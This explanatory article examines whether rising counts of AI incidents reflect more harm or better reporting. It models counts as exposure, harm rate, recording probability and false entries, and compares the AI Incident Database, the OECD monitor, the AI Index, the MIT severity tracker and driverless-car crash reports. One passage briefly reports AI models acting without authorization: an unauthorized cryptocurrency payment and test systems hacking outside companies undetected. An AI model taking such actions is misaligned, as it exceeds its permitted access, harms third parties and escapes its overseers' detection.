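# Are AI incidents rising, or only the reports of them?

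## What a count of AI incidents measures

An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project to which anyone can submit a report. Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The entries vary widely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database editor's summary of three months of additions, lists a robotaxi that floodwater swept off a road in San Antonio, a scammer who cloned a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call, and a college graduation in Arizona where an AI name reader skipped some graduates.

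Yearly totals of AI incidents have risen steeply. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual review, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. No year before 2022 reached 100. Journalists cite such figures as evidence about harm. Booth (2026), for example, wrote in TIME magazine that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer over the past year, then immediately cited a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024.

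AI is quite possibly doing more harm, but other figures support that conclusion less clearly. Stanford HAI also reports a survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organizations that did have incidents, however, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a larger, automated database, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if AI became safer, but also if newspapers printed more about product launches and share prices.

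### The equation

Suppose people use some kind of AI system E times in a year, where a use might be a conversation, a mile driven or a face scanned. Each use causes h harmful events on average, so the true total for the year is E × h. Only a share p of those events ends up in the database. The database also holds f entries that do not stand for a separate real event: duplicates, a story about a trend filed as if it were an event, an item in which AI turned out to have no part. The recorded count C is then

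C = E × h × p + f

with E for exposure, h for the harm rate, p for the recording probability and f for false entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify the same three factors (reporting, exposure, and harm per unit of exposure) as tangled together in any raw count. The term f makes the clutter explicit.

For a trend, ratios are handier than levels. If false entries are few enough to ignore, the growth of the count from year 1 to year 2 is

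C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁)

The AI Incident Database's count rose by about 56% in 2025. If exposure doubled and p stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%, because 1.56 / 2 = 0.78. If exposure and harm per use both stayed the same, a rise in p from 5% to 7.8% explains the whole increase. The count would also rise by 56% if exposure tripled, harm per use halved and p rose by a factor of 1.04 (3 × 0.5 × 1.04 = 1.56). The count gives only the product of these three ratios, so working out any one of them requires outside evidence on the other two.

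False entries can distort the trend further when their share changes. Suppose 10 of the first year's 100 entries are false, and 39 of the second year's 156. The total rises by 56%, but the number of real events recorded rises by only 30%, from 90 to 117, because 29 of the 56 extra entries are false. Where false entries affect the result, the analyst has to subtract them from each year's count before taking the ratio.

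C counts each entry once, no matter how much harm it describes. The graduation in Arizona adds one to the total, and so does a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that, according to prosecutors, used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The count can therefore rise while the damage falls, or the reverse, even if the record is complete.

Analysts also choose the unit of exposure. If the average chatbot user holds twice as many conversations as last year and each conversation is 22% less likely to do harm, then harm per conversation is down 22% but harm per user is up 56%. To keep analysts from making this choice without noticing, Mengesha and colleagues have them fill in a sentence before they count anything, specifying the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the harmful events to be counted and the period.

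### Three questions that people run together

"Are AI incidents rising?" can refer to total harm (E × h), harm per use (h), or the completeness of the record (p). The answers can differ, and which one matters depends on who is asking.

Total harm matters to those who deal with the consequences, such as a police fraud unit, a crisis line, or a legislature deciding what to take up next. A fraud unit has to handle a larger caseload whether the tools became more dangerous or more people have them.

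Harm per use matters to a developer deciding whether a new version is safe enough to release, to a regulator checking whether a safeguard worked, and to an insurer setting a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, compares incidents with usage to help set insurance prices.

People who run incident databases and write reporting rules want complete records, so a rising count can be good news for them. A government that starts to require incident reports should expect a jump in the first year. Officials would be wrong to read that jump as a rise in harm, because it shows that the rule is working.

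In the worked example with doubled exposure, total harm rose by 56% while harm per use fell by 22%. The fraud unit therefore needs more staff even though the developer's safeguards are probably working. Mengesha and colleagues classify harms by the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. A harm is "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is growing or flat, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. It is "concentrating" if exposure is shrinking but harm per exposure is not, and "receding" if harm per exposure is falling and exposure is not growing. They do not classify a harm when the data cannot support an estimate of either trend. They argue that a rise in harm calls for measures on deployment or access if it comes mainly from exposure, and for work on the mechanism that does the damage if it comes mainly from harm per exposure. They also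 warn that total harm can be large and growing even when the label is "mitigating".

The scheme works least well for deliberate misuse. Miles driven are a fair measure of the opportunity for a robotaxi crash, but the number of people who use image generators is a poor guide to how many fraudsters are at work. Mengesha and colleagues concede that attackers do not identify themselves and that failed attacks go unreported, and they could not classify two of their own test cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams. For these harms E is close to a guess, so any figure for h is too.

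### How an event gets into the record

The recording probability p combines the probabilities of passing several stages. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass six before it appears in a public database. It must be detected, attributed to AI, recorded, disclosed, and picked up by the database, and it must fit the database's definition.

Even companies that log everything their models do can be slow to detect an incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a page on which OpenAI lists 19 cases of its models acting without authorization. Most date from May or June 2026, and the company found or disclosed them months later; it did not discover an unauthorized cryptocurrency payment made on June 26 until September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that AI systems under test at Anthropic had hacked into three outside companies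 earlier in the year without anyone detecting it. It is hard to judge how many more such cases there are. According to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies examining tens of thousands of incidents in September, far more than the 1,828 entries the AI Incident Database had reached across all years and all kinds of harm. Many of the incidents under review may prove trivial or harmless, so the ratio of the two figures can't be taken as p.

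Attribution means that someone recognizes the part AI played in an incident. A person who is refused a loan gets a letter and may never learn that a model scored the application. For the incident to be counted, someone must then record it, and the record must survive.

A company seldom gains by publicizing its own failures, and the law does little to change this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine those reports or share them with the public. California's law on frontier developers covers only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. Some sectors, such as driverless cars, have stricter rules.

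Pickup depends on what editors and contributors look for. After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier incidents that media outside the country had passed over. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editor was researching. The search also added incidents from 2025. Stanford HAI notes that totals for past years keep changing in this way, so p for a given year can keep rising long after the year ends.

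The event must also match the database's definition of an incident. Definitions differ between databases, so one may include an event that another excludes, and p changes as soon as an editor rewrites the definition.

Because an event must clear every stage, the probabilities multiply. If each of the six stages lets through 60% of what reaches it, p is 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7%. If each stage improves to 65%, a change that hardly anyone would notice at any single stage, p becomes 7.5%, and the count rises by 62% with no change in what AI systems do.

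An event passes through the stages more easily if it is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and if it happens in an English-speaking country to someone with the means to complain. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates will get through. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a harm that would not, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

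Studies that draw on the databases have the same skew. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, lists among its limitations that large, English-speaking AI firms are over-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble rarely produce a reportable event. Its records all come through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contains a child's own account of harm.

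This unevenness can create a trend by itself, because p is an average over different kinds of harm. Suppose half of robotaxi crashes are recorded, but only one in a thousand unfair credit decisions. In a year when robotaxis spread to more cities, crashes make up a larger share of all harms and p rises, even though neither kind of event has become easier to record.

### The dark figure

Criminologists call the events missing from a record the "dark figure". The idea goes back to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who worked on French court records in the early 19th century and saw that they covered an unknown fraction of all crimes. He assumed that known crimes keep a roughly steady ratio to all crimes, in which case the known ones still show the trend.

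In the notation above, the dark figure is E × h × (1 − p), and Quetelet's assumption is that p does not change. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in one year and 1,560 in the next, and p is 5% in both. The database gets 50 entries, then 78, and this 56% growth matches the true growth because the missing events grew in proportion, from 950 to 1,482. Now suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in each year and p rises from 5% to 7.8%. The database again gets 50 entries, then 78, so its contents would look the same as in the first case even though harm did not grow.

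A record that misses most incidents can still be a good guide to a trend if the share it misses stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods, because stable biases cancel if the method of measurement stays fixed. But when a record catches only a small share of events, better recording alone can raise the count a lot. It can multiply the count by up to twenty if the record catches 5% of events, but can add at most 11% if the record already catches 90%.

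There is little reason to think that p has held steady for AI incidents, and the direction of any change is open to dispute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing effects on reporting to the AI Incident Database. Public attention brings in more reports as AI use grows, which makes harm seem to track usage more closely than it does. But as AI becomes routine, a single failure is less likely to make the news. The paper suggests that underreporting far outweighs the effect of attention, though it presents this as a suspicion, not a measurement. If growing underreporting has lowered p, the 55% rise in 2025 understates the growth in harm.

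Crime statistics are the closest precedent for counts of AI incidents, because both depend on people noticing an event, recognizing what it was, reporting it and recording it, often against the wishes of whoever was responsible. Criminologists have spent decades testing police figures against independent evidence, such as victimization surveys, which ask a random sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they told the police.

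## How news-based AI incident databases produce their yearly totals

Most of the AI incident totals in circulation come from two databases. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to sort the world's news every day. Both depend mainly on journalists, so they miss most of the harm that no reporter covers. Their totals are very different, even though they draw on much the same coverage.

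### Submission and editing at the AIID

An AIID entry begins when someone submits a source, usually a news article but sometimes an academic paper, a court filing or a social media post. Most contributors send in things they happen to read. Some set up keyword alerts or search the foreign press with machine translation. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them (84%), an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934.

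The chance that an event gets recorded, p, therefore depends heavily on what a hundred or so people read. If a prolific contributor changes jobs or becomes interested in one kind of story, the yearly total can change even if the number of actual incidents stays the same.

An editor then checks each submission against the database's broad definition of an incident, under which an AI system only has to be implicated. For example, one entry from September 2026 concerns a California police officer who used a license-plate reader network to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The editors keep a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet led to an incident.

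If a submission describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to the existing entry so that a heavily covered event isn't counted many times. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's size as over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

It is often unclear, though, what counts as a single event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and they see a tension between recording one entry for the whole affair and recording one for each family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first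 lady, has a single entry, and so does a Russian campaign in Latin America that involved many separate acts.

Popular chatbots make incidents harder to count, because an error that is rare in any one conversation can still affect thousands of users. The AIID's total is closer to a count of distinct stories than of people harmed, and its editors have proposed cataloging repeated errors as "variants" of a known incident if the system, cause and type of harm match. That would keep the list readable, but a failure that recurs ten thousand times might then add no more to the total than one that happens once.

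Editors' working time also limits the total. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Index chapter that carries the incident figures, says the manual process produces better records but slows additions. The pace has picked up recently. The AI Incident Database added a little over sixty incidents in June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. Atherton counted 108 from November 2025 through January 2026, or 36 a month, and the batch for May through July 2026 averaged 49 a month. The highest incident number on the database's home page rose from 1,361 at the end of January to 1,697 on September 21, 2026, an average of roughly 44 a month. Some of these additions concern events from years ago, so the figures reflect the editors' pace at least as much as the rate at which AI causes harm.

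### Automated sorting at the OECD

People play little part in the daily running of the OECD's monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that report the same happening. The monitor takes the clusters that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
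2. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards clusters that seem irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, hazards, where it could plausibly do so, and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles in each cluster, and the cluster takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and another model judges whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the monitor gains a new entry.

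The monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat any later article as a separate event. One death could therefore produce three entries if it makes the news in March, the family sues in August, and the company settles the following January. Follow-up coverage also builds up as old cases move through the courts, so duplicates can increase even in a year with no new harm.

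Mengesha and colleagues ran into the problem when they searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and "composite narratives" (articles about a pattern rather than an event), one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the equation, f accounts for the other 7 entries in 2024 and the other 74 in 2025.

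A similar search of the AIID returned 12 entries for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests of chatbots and three composites. The two searches filtered entries slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but the smaller database seems to have held at least as many distinct cases. Suicides linked to chatbots attract unusually heavy coverage and many lawsuits, so duplication is probably less severe for most other harms.

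The monitor's series also has a break in November 2024, when the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to a language model for classifying events. In September 2025 it was still relabeling the earlier entries with the new method. Unless that relabeling is complete, any trend line that crosses November 2024 partly reflects the change of classifier. A switch to a newer language model could cause another break.

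### Why one database is ten times the size of the other

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026. The OECD's monitor held 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Hazards account for about 41% of the difference between the two totals. The AIID counts near misses as incidents but files most other potential harm under "issues", which its total excludes.

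Without hazards, the monitor is still more than six times as large. Some of the difference comes from wider coverage, since the software works in many languages and doesn't rely on volunteers to notice stories. The rest comes from split events and composite narratives. Nobody has measured how much each contributes across the whole monitor, but the self-harm search suggests that duplication could account for a large part of the difference.

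Stanford HAI reports that the monitor logged 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest month so far, with a six-month average of 326. The AIID total for the whole of 2025 was 362. Both databases show a sharp increase, according to Stanford HAI, but they probably draw on heavily overlapping press coverage, so their agreement is less evidence of a real rise than two independent counts would be. If newspapers take more interest in AI failures, both counts go up.

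The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage rather than its raw count. Shares are less sensitive to the overall volume of AI news, but they can only show which harms the press covers more relative to others.

### The AI Index and its changing baseline

Most people see these totals in the AI Index, which has charted yearly incidents in each edition since at least 2023. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) took its figures from the AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. The repository listed 260 of these for 2021, 26 times as many as for 2012. The following year, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) used the AIID instead and moved AIAAIC to a footnote. In the next edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) contains the most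 quoted figure, 233 incidents in 2024, a rise of 56.4%.

| AI Index edition | Database | Newest year counted | Incidents | Stated change | Count for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 260 | 26 times the 2012 count | not stated |
| 2024 | AIID | 2023 | 123 | up 32.3% | 93 (implied) |
| 2025 | AIID | 2024 | 233 | up 56.4% | 149 (implied) |
| 2026 | AIID | 2025 | 362 | up from 233, or 55% | 233 |

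Because the database changed, the 2023 edition's figure can't be compared with the next edition's. Joining the two would show AI incidents falling by 53%, from 260 in 2021 to 123 in 2023. But the AIID has fewer than 100 incidents for every year before 2022, so the database used in the 2023 edition counted more than two and a half times as many incidents for 2021 as the AIID did.

Readers can easily miss a break like this when others republish the data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its series from the AIID by way of the Index, but its title still uses AIAAIC's phrase "incidents and controversies". Its two examples, a deepfake of President Zelenskyy surrendering and the monitoring of prisoners' phone calls, are ones Ngo had taken from AIAAIC.

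The AIID's total for a year can also grow after that year ends. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies a 2023 count of about 149 (233 / 1.564). The database therefore gained about 26 incidents for 2023 between the two counts, an increase of 21%.

The growth rate for 2024 therefore depends on when the 2023 figure was read from the database. The 2024 count is 89% higher than the 123 incidents first published for 2023, but 56% higher than the revised figure of 149. The 56% probably understates the growth, because the revised 2023 count includes an extra year of additions. The 89% compares two counts of about the same age, assuming that Stanford reads the database at a similar time each year. Comparing counts of the same age is usually the better way to measure a trend.

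The 2026 edition's highlights report that incidents rose to 362 in 2025, "up from 233 in 2024". The previous year's edition also gave 233 for 2024, though late additions should have raised that count since then. The most likely explanation is that the 2026 edition compares a new count for 2025 with an old one for 2024. If the 2024 count had grown by 21%, as the 2023 count did, it would have been about 282, and the rise in 2025 would have been only 28%.

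The two published growth rates, 56% for 2024 and 55% for 2025, probably rest on different kinds of comparison, so their similarity doesn't show that growth was steady. Growth slowed from 89% to 55% if each year's incidents are counted equally long after the year ended, and from 56% to an estimated 28% if both years in a comparison are counted on the same date. Recorded incidents were still rising quickly in 2025, but probably less quickly than in 2024.

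### Late additions and reporting delay

On September 21, 2026, at least two of the five newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's home page concerned events from earlier years. Incident 1690, based on an article from October 2022, is about a Kansas police lieutenant who used license-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Incident 1691 is about a knife attack on three small boys in Zürich in October 2024. The attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it, which the press reported from the indictment shortly before his trial. These incidents raise the totals for 2022 and 2024, respectively.

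The two delays have different causes. In the Kansas case, an article had been available for almost four years before anyone submitted it, and a more thorough search could have found it sooner. In the Zürich case, the press covered the attack immediately, but the reports of ChatGPT's role that the entry relies on came almost two years later, so more editors would not have shortened the delay by much.

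Because entries arrive late, the newest months in a chart by date of event usually look low. Suppose a database will eventually hold 40 incidents from every month, but holds only 50% of them at the end of the month itself, 70% two months later and 90% a year later. A chart drawn at the end of December shows 20 incidents for December, 28 for October and 36 for the previous December. The line falls by 44% over the year, even though every month will eventually have the same number of incidents.

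Analysts can handle this by leaving out the most recent year, comparing counts made equally long after each year ended, or estimating G from past revisions and dividing the count by it. Ngo left 2022 out of the 2023 edition because AIAAIC takes a long time to vet submissions. Based on the Index's figures, the AIID's first count for 2023 appears to have been at most 83% complete (123 / 149), and the true share is lower if contributors are still finding incidents from that year.

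Delay in adding incidents makes the latest year's total too small, so it can't by itself explain the rise in the yearly totals. But a shortening delay could explain part of it. The AIID's editors have been adding incidents faster, so the first count for 2025 may have been more complete than the first count for 2024. In that case, even the same-age growth of 55% overstates the growth in incidents in 2025.

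The people who publish the figures give similar warnings. Reuel wrote in 2024 that tracking improves as awareness grows, which suggests that records of earlier years have more gaps. In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), an editor of the database attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny.

### Grading severity with a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is an attempt to record how serious each incident was, which the yearly totals leave out. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports behind each incident and labels it by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The tool also stores a short reason for each label so that people can trace its mistakes, according to a post on the database's blog.

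Severity seems to be rising in at least one category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that, for toxic and malicious content, the model has rated fewer incidents "negligible" each year for the past seven years. For direct environmental damage, only one incident in the whole database scored above negligible.

The mix of incidents has changed too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Booth's figure for malicious use, an eightfold rise in reports since 2022, is also based on the tracker's labels. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

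The reliability of the severity trend depends on the labels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first check, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and labeled the incidents under the same instructions as the model. For severity, each reviewer gave every incident ten ratings, one per type of harm. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

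The two reviewers' agreement score was 0.31 for severity, or "fair" on the conventional scale, and 0.56, or "moderate", for the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is a low standard, because the two experts disagreed substantially about how bad the harm was even though they had the same reports. A model that does only equally well still leaves a lot of noise in the ratings.

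The models did worst on the EU risk tiers. Four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict, though Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time, was not one of them. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five classifications. However, they tested the new wording on the same ten incidents they had used to develop it, and they plan to check it on others.

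These results support some trends more than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the share of incidents in the EU's "unacceptable" tier rising each year since 2022, to 4% in 2025. Four percent of the 362 incidents counted by the AI Index is about 14, so a few changed labels could alter the pattern, and the models performed worst on this classification. The tracker also shows a rising share of intentional harm since 2021. That trend is better supported, because every model comfortably exceeded the human baseline on questions of cause.

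Random errors in the severity ratings would blur a trend more than they would create one, so the drop in "negligible" scores may well reflect a real change in the incidents the database contains. But that change could come from selection, because journalists may stop covering trivial AI failures as they become routine, which would make the reported incidents more serious on average. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also plans to relabel the whole database with a newer model, so the published severity trends may shift even if the incidents stay the same.

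### What the totals can support

Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower bound on harm because so much goes unreported. They argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most types of harm. This is reasonable for most purposes, but analysts should count distinct cases before calling a total a minimum. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the minimum from the OECD's monitor was three cases, not 77. The AIID accepts allegations, some of which may turn out to be wrong, so its minimum is for alleged harm.

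A minimum count can settle some disputes. Six cases are enough to refute a claim that a type of harm never happens, and a regulator can act on a large minimum without knowing the full number. The entries also describe who got hurt, which system was involved and how things went wrong, which a developer needs to know to prevent a repeat.

The totals are weak evidence about trends, since better recording alone can raise them. Judging how much of the rise is real requires a source that doesn't depend on journalists. No such source exists for most AI harms, but companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report crashes to a federal regulator.

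## Driverless cars: news counts against mandatory crash reports

Driverless cars are a rare case in which the law makes companies report harm from an AI system and usage figures exist. Researchers can therefore check news-based counts against the required reports and calculate crashes per mile. Two teams with some members in common did this in 2026. One found that the AI Incident Database's count barely tracks the collisions companies report to California. The other found that crashes per mile fell by about 42% between 2024 and 2025, though part of that fall probably comes from a change in the federal rules halfway through 2025.

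### What companies must report

California has the older system. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. The state penalizes those that don't.

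In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, set up a national crash-reporting system through its Standing General Order. The order applies to the companies it names, of which there were 106 as of May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive human. A company must report a crash if either kind of system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

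NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash if someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes by the 15th of the next month. Fines run up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

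The federal order doesn't collect mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA declined to add it because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from the insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, adds that companies needn't disclose whether a human driver was on board for the miles they log. In the equation's notation, NHTSA collects only C, while California collects both C and E.

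Even mandatory records have gaps, because a company can report only the crashes it learns about. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, driverless cars tend to have advanced sensors and data links, so their operators can usually report in detail and on time. Makers of driver-assistance systems may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. So the recording probability p is probably close to 1 for serious driverless crashes and lower for crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems. A carmaker that installs better data links will report more crashes even if the actual number of crashes stays the same.

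### Comparing the AIID with California's reports

Abraham and colleagues compared 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with the DMV's collision reports over 85 overlapping months. Their percentages fit 85 months, but the dates they give for the overlap, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. If the extra 11 months come after February 2025, when their AIID series ends, those months would contain no AIID incidents and would lower the agreement between the two sources.

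Their method has three adjustments, which they borrow from disease surveillance:

1. *Delay.* They measured the gap between each incident and the reports of it, and fitted a curve to those gaps. The average gap was 170 days, but the curve's median is only about 17, so a small number of very late reports pull up the average. They then scaled up the latest six months to allow for incidents that had not yet reached the database.
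2. *Exposure.* They divided incidents by autonomous miles driven in California. The mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so they had to use raw counts for earlier months.
3. *Media attention.* For deepfakes, their other test case, they used Google search volume to estimate how far publicity inflates the count. For cars they made no such correction, on the assumption that bursts of coverage after fatal crashes are too short to bias reporting.

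The two monthly series are only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. The correlation is highest, at 0.199, when each month's AIID count is matched with the DMV count from two months earlier, and no shift of up to six months gives a statistically significant result.

A correlation near 1 was never possible, however, because the AIID has so few incidents. The DMV received 793 collision reports, or roughly ten a month, while the AIID had no incidents in most months and never more than four. If the number of collisions varied from month to month with a standard deviation of five, and newspapers covered a random 7% of them throughout, chance alone would limit the correlation to about 0.4. The actual figure is well below that, so the small number of AIID incidents probably explains only part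 of the mismatch.

The two series also cover different events. The DMV counts collisions in California by companies with autonomous vehicles. The AIID's 75 incidents come from many places and include cases about Tesla's driver assistance and a 2017 case about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. The comparison therefore partly tests whether California's collisions resemble vehicle-related AI stories from everywhere. Matching individual AIID incidents to DMV reports would be more informative and would also estimate p directly.

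### Phases and kappa

Abraham and colleagues next sorted every month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase depends on how far the month's count is from the average and whether the count has been rising over three months. The AIID and DMV series were in the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%).

Some agreement would happen by chance, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, a simpler relative of the score used to check the MIT tracker's labels. Kappa compares the actual agreement with what random labeling would produce if each series kept its own mix of phases. Here chance agreement is 9.7%, which gives

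κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That is barely better than chance, so the AIID's phases are close to useless as a guide to the DMV's.

The classification scheme accounts for some of this disagreement. It labels every month without an AIID incident "no evidenced occurrence", which applied to 46 of the 85 months. The DMV series never gets that label, because California had at least one collision every month. The two series therefore had to disagree in those 46 months, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40 even if they had matched in every other month.

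The phases also depend on the thresholds. A month with a single AIID incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above average. If its count isn't rising, it is "endemic and unmitigated" with a threshold of 0.3 and "endemic and mitigated" with a threshold of 0.5. Changing the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 relabels 26 of the 128 months in the full AIID series. Abraham and colleagues state a threshold of 0.3, but their published totals match 0.5.

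### Changepoints

A changepoint is a date when the typical level or trend of a series shifts. Abraham and colleagues searched for changepoints with an algorithm called PELT, which cuts a series into segments and measures how far each month's value is from its segment's average. More cuts always give a closer fit, so the algorithm adds a fixed penalty for each cut and selects the cuts with the lowest total. A higher penalty produces fewer changepoints.

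With the same penalty for both series, PELT found five changepoints in the DMV data and three in the AIID data. Only two of the dates match. The table also includes the dates that Abraham and colleagues picked by reading the AIID's reports.

| Date | DMV collisions (PELT) | AIID incidents (PELT) | AIID reports (expert reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | before the series | before the series | yes |
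| April 2020 | yes | | |
| February 2021 | yes | yes | |
| December 2021 | yes | | |
| June 2022 | | | yes |
| October 2022 | | yes | |
| August 2023 | yes | | |
| October 2023 | | | yes |
| November 2024 | yes | yes | |

The penalty for the car data was tuned to make changepoints line up with known industry events, so the changepoint dates are weak evidence that those events changed anything. A single penalty also affects a series that runs from 0 to 4 differently from one that runs to 22, unless the analyst first puts them on the same scale.

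News counts and mandatory reports diverged after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its operations. In the DMV's reports, Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the level of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage. The increase isn't statistically significant, but it undercuts their assumption that publicity doesn't bias the car data. They ran the same before-and-after test for 17 events (crashes, regulations, company decisions and launches), and none had a statistically significant effect on the AIID series.

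Adjusting for mileage doesn't make the AIID's trend much clearer. In the four years with mileage data, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate declined, but a slope at least that steep would appear about 27% of the time if there were no trend. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in deployment, not in risk, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but their figures support it only weakly, because they divide incidents from many places by miles driven in California. The mileage also comes from testing reports, so it may leave out commercial trips.

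### Can experts see what the statistics miss?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't identify the phases, and that people who know the industry should identify them. They report in their abstract that experts reading the AIID find turning points that the statistics don't show.

Their expert reading works by elimination. They dropped the Tesla incidents, because a human was supposed to be supervising the car, and set aside a few incidents from small trials outside California. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so a lasting change in the number of incidents should come from a change in miles driven. That led them to look for reports of companies entering or leaving the market, and they picked out three:

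- a collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus in February 2016, which they treat as the start of the risk in California
- a Cruise crash with several injuries in San Francisco in June 2022, which they take as a sign of Cruise's expansion
- the Cruise accident of October 2023, after which the company left the market

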